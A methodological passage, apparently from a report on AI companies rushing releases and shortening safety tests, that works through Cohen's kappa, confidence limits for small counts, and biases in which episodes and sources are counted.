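Researchers who classify texts usually ask two people to do it separately and then measure how often they agree. Simple agreement can look impressive when most of it is luck. If both coders put nearly everything under "unnamed competition", they will often match even if neither reads carefully. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

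A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Suppose two people classify 20 statements about rushed releases and choose the same category for 16 of them, so their observed agreement is 0.80. The first person puts 12 statements under "domestic rival", 6 under "unnamed competition" and 2 under "foreign rival". The second puts 12, 5 and 3 in those categories, respectively.

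Chance agreement is the product of the two coders' shares for each category, summed across the categories. The products are 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36 for domestic rivals, 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075 for unnamed competition, and 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.015 for foreign rivals, which add up to 0.45. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.45) / (1 − 0.45), or about 0.64, meaning the coders' agreement was a little under two-thirds of the way from chance to perfect.

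The count of eight episodes has no kappa because only one person coded it. A second coder would help, but kappa would be unstable with so few cases. If chance agreement stayed at 0.45, disagreeing on one more episode would lower kappa by about 0.23. It would be more useful for both coders to classify each statement by a source and then discuss any disagreements.

High agreement wouldn't make the explanations true, either. Two careful coders could agree perfectly that a litigant blamed Google when the litigant was wrong.

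### How little eight cases can prove

The zero for foreign rivals in the insider column does not rule them out as a common cause of rushed releases. Even if eight rushed releases had been picked at random and none had a foreign cause, foreign rivals could still be a cause of almost a third of all rushes, at 95 per cent confidence. If the true share is p, the probability of finding none in eight is (1 − p)⁸, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 31 per cent.

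No insider gave a cause for Grok 4 or for o3-mini and deep research, so these two episodes can't show what insiders would have said. Insiders gave no foreign cause in the remaining six, which raises the upper limit for insiders from 31 per cent to about 39 per cent.

Timing also weakens the comparison. Four of the eight episodes happened before DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, when few people in American AI companies had a reason to blame a Chinese model. Only the last four can show whether R1 changed anything. Foreign rivals appear in two of those four when all sources are counted.

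Insiders gave causes for two of the later episodes, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and named no Chinese company in either. With only two cases, the true share of later episodes blamed on Chinese companies could still be as high as 78 per cent. The count is therefore good evidence that American companies hurried before Chinese competition became a common explanation, but poor evidence of how much that competition has mattered since.

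These calculations assume a random sample, but the eight episodes are releases that attracted reporters, lawsuits or public complaints. The percentages show only how uncertain the result would be if the cases had been chosen at random, and they don't correct for bias in how the cases were selected.

### Which rushes are missing

OpenAI accounts for four of the eight episodes, or five of nine if GPT-5.2 is included. The episodes are not fully independent, because several of OpenAI's launches involved the same executives, and some of the same employees may have described more than one launch. If Altman worried mostly about Google, his view would affect several entries, while a manager at Meta or Anthropic who worried mostly about DeepSeek would not appear in the count.

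The count doesn't show whether OpenAI rushes more than other companies, because its prominence could also come from having more former employees willing to talk, more reporters covering it and more lawsuits.

The reporting is also mostly in English and about American companies. None of the eight releases came from a Chinese developer, although Chinese companies may shorten their tests too. If DeepSeek had rushed a model to beat OpenAI, that would count as a foreign cause under the same rules. The totals cover what people said about American companies and don't measure how often competition between countries shortens safety tests worldwide.

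When reports cite anonymous sources, readers can't tell whether two reports rely on the same people. Lawsuits that repeat press reports can make this worse. Tech Policy Press pointed out that the Raine family's lawsuit takes the remark about GPT-4o's launch party from The Washington Post, so a coder could mistakenly record the lawsuit and the newspaper's source as two independent witnesses. Counting each cause once per episode keeps this mistake from inflating the totals, but it doesn't make the original source more reliable.

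Late and missing safety reports are also easier to discover than short testing windows. They account for three of the eight episodes and offer the least evidence about motives, since only one of the three has an explanation from an insider, and that explanation is indirect.

Outside evaluators have reasons not to report rushed testing. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between them and the companies they assess, along with possible conflicts of interest. An evaluator who complains about a short testing window may not get access to the next model. The count leaves out rushed testing that neither staff nor testers disclosed, and nobody knows whether the companies involved were more worried about American or Chinese rivals.
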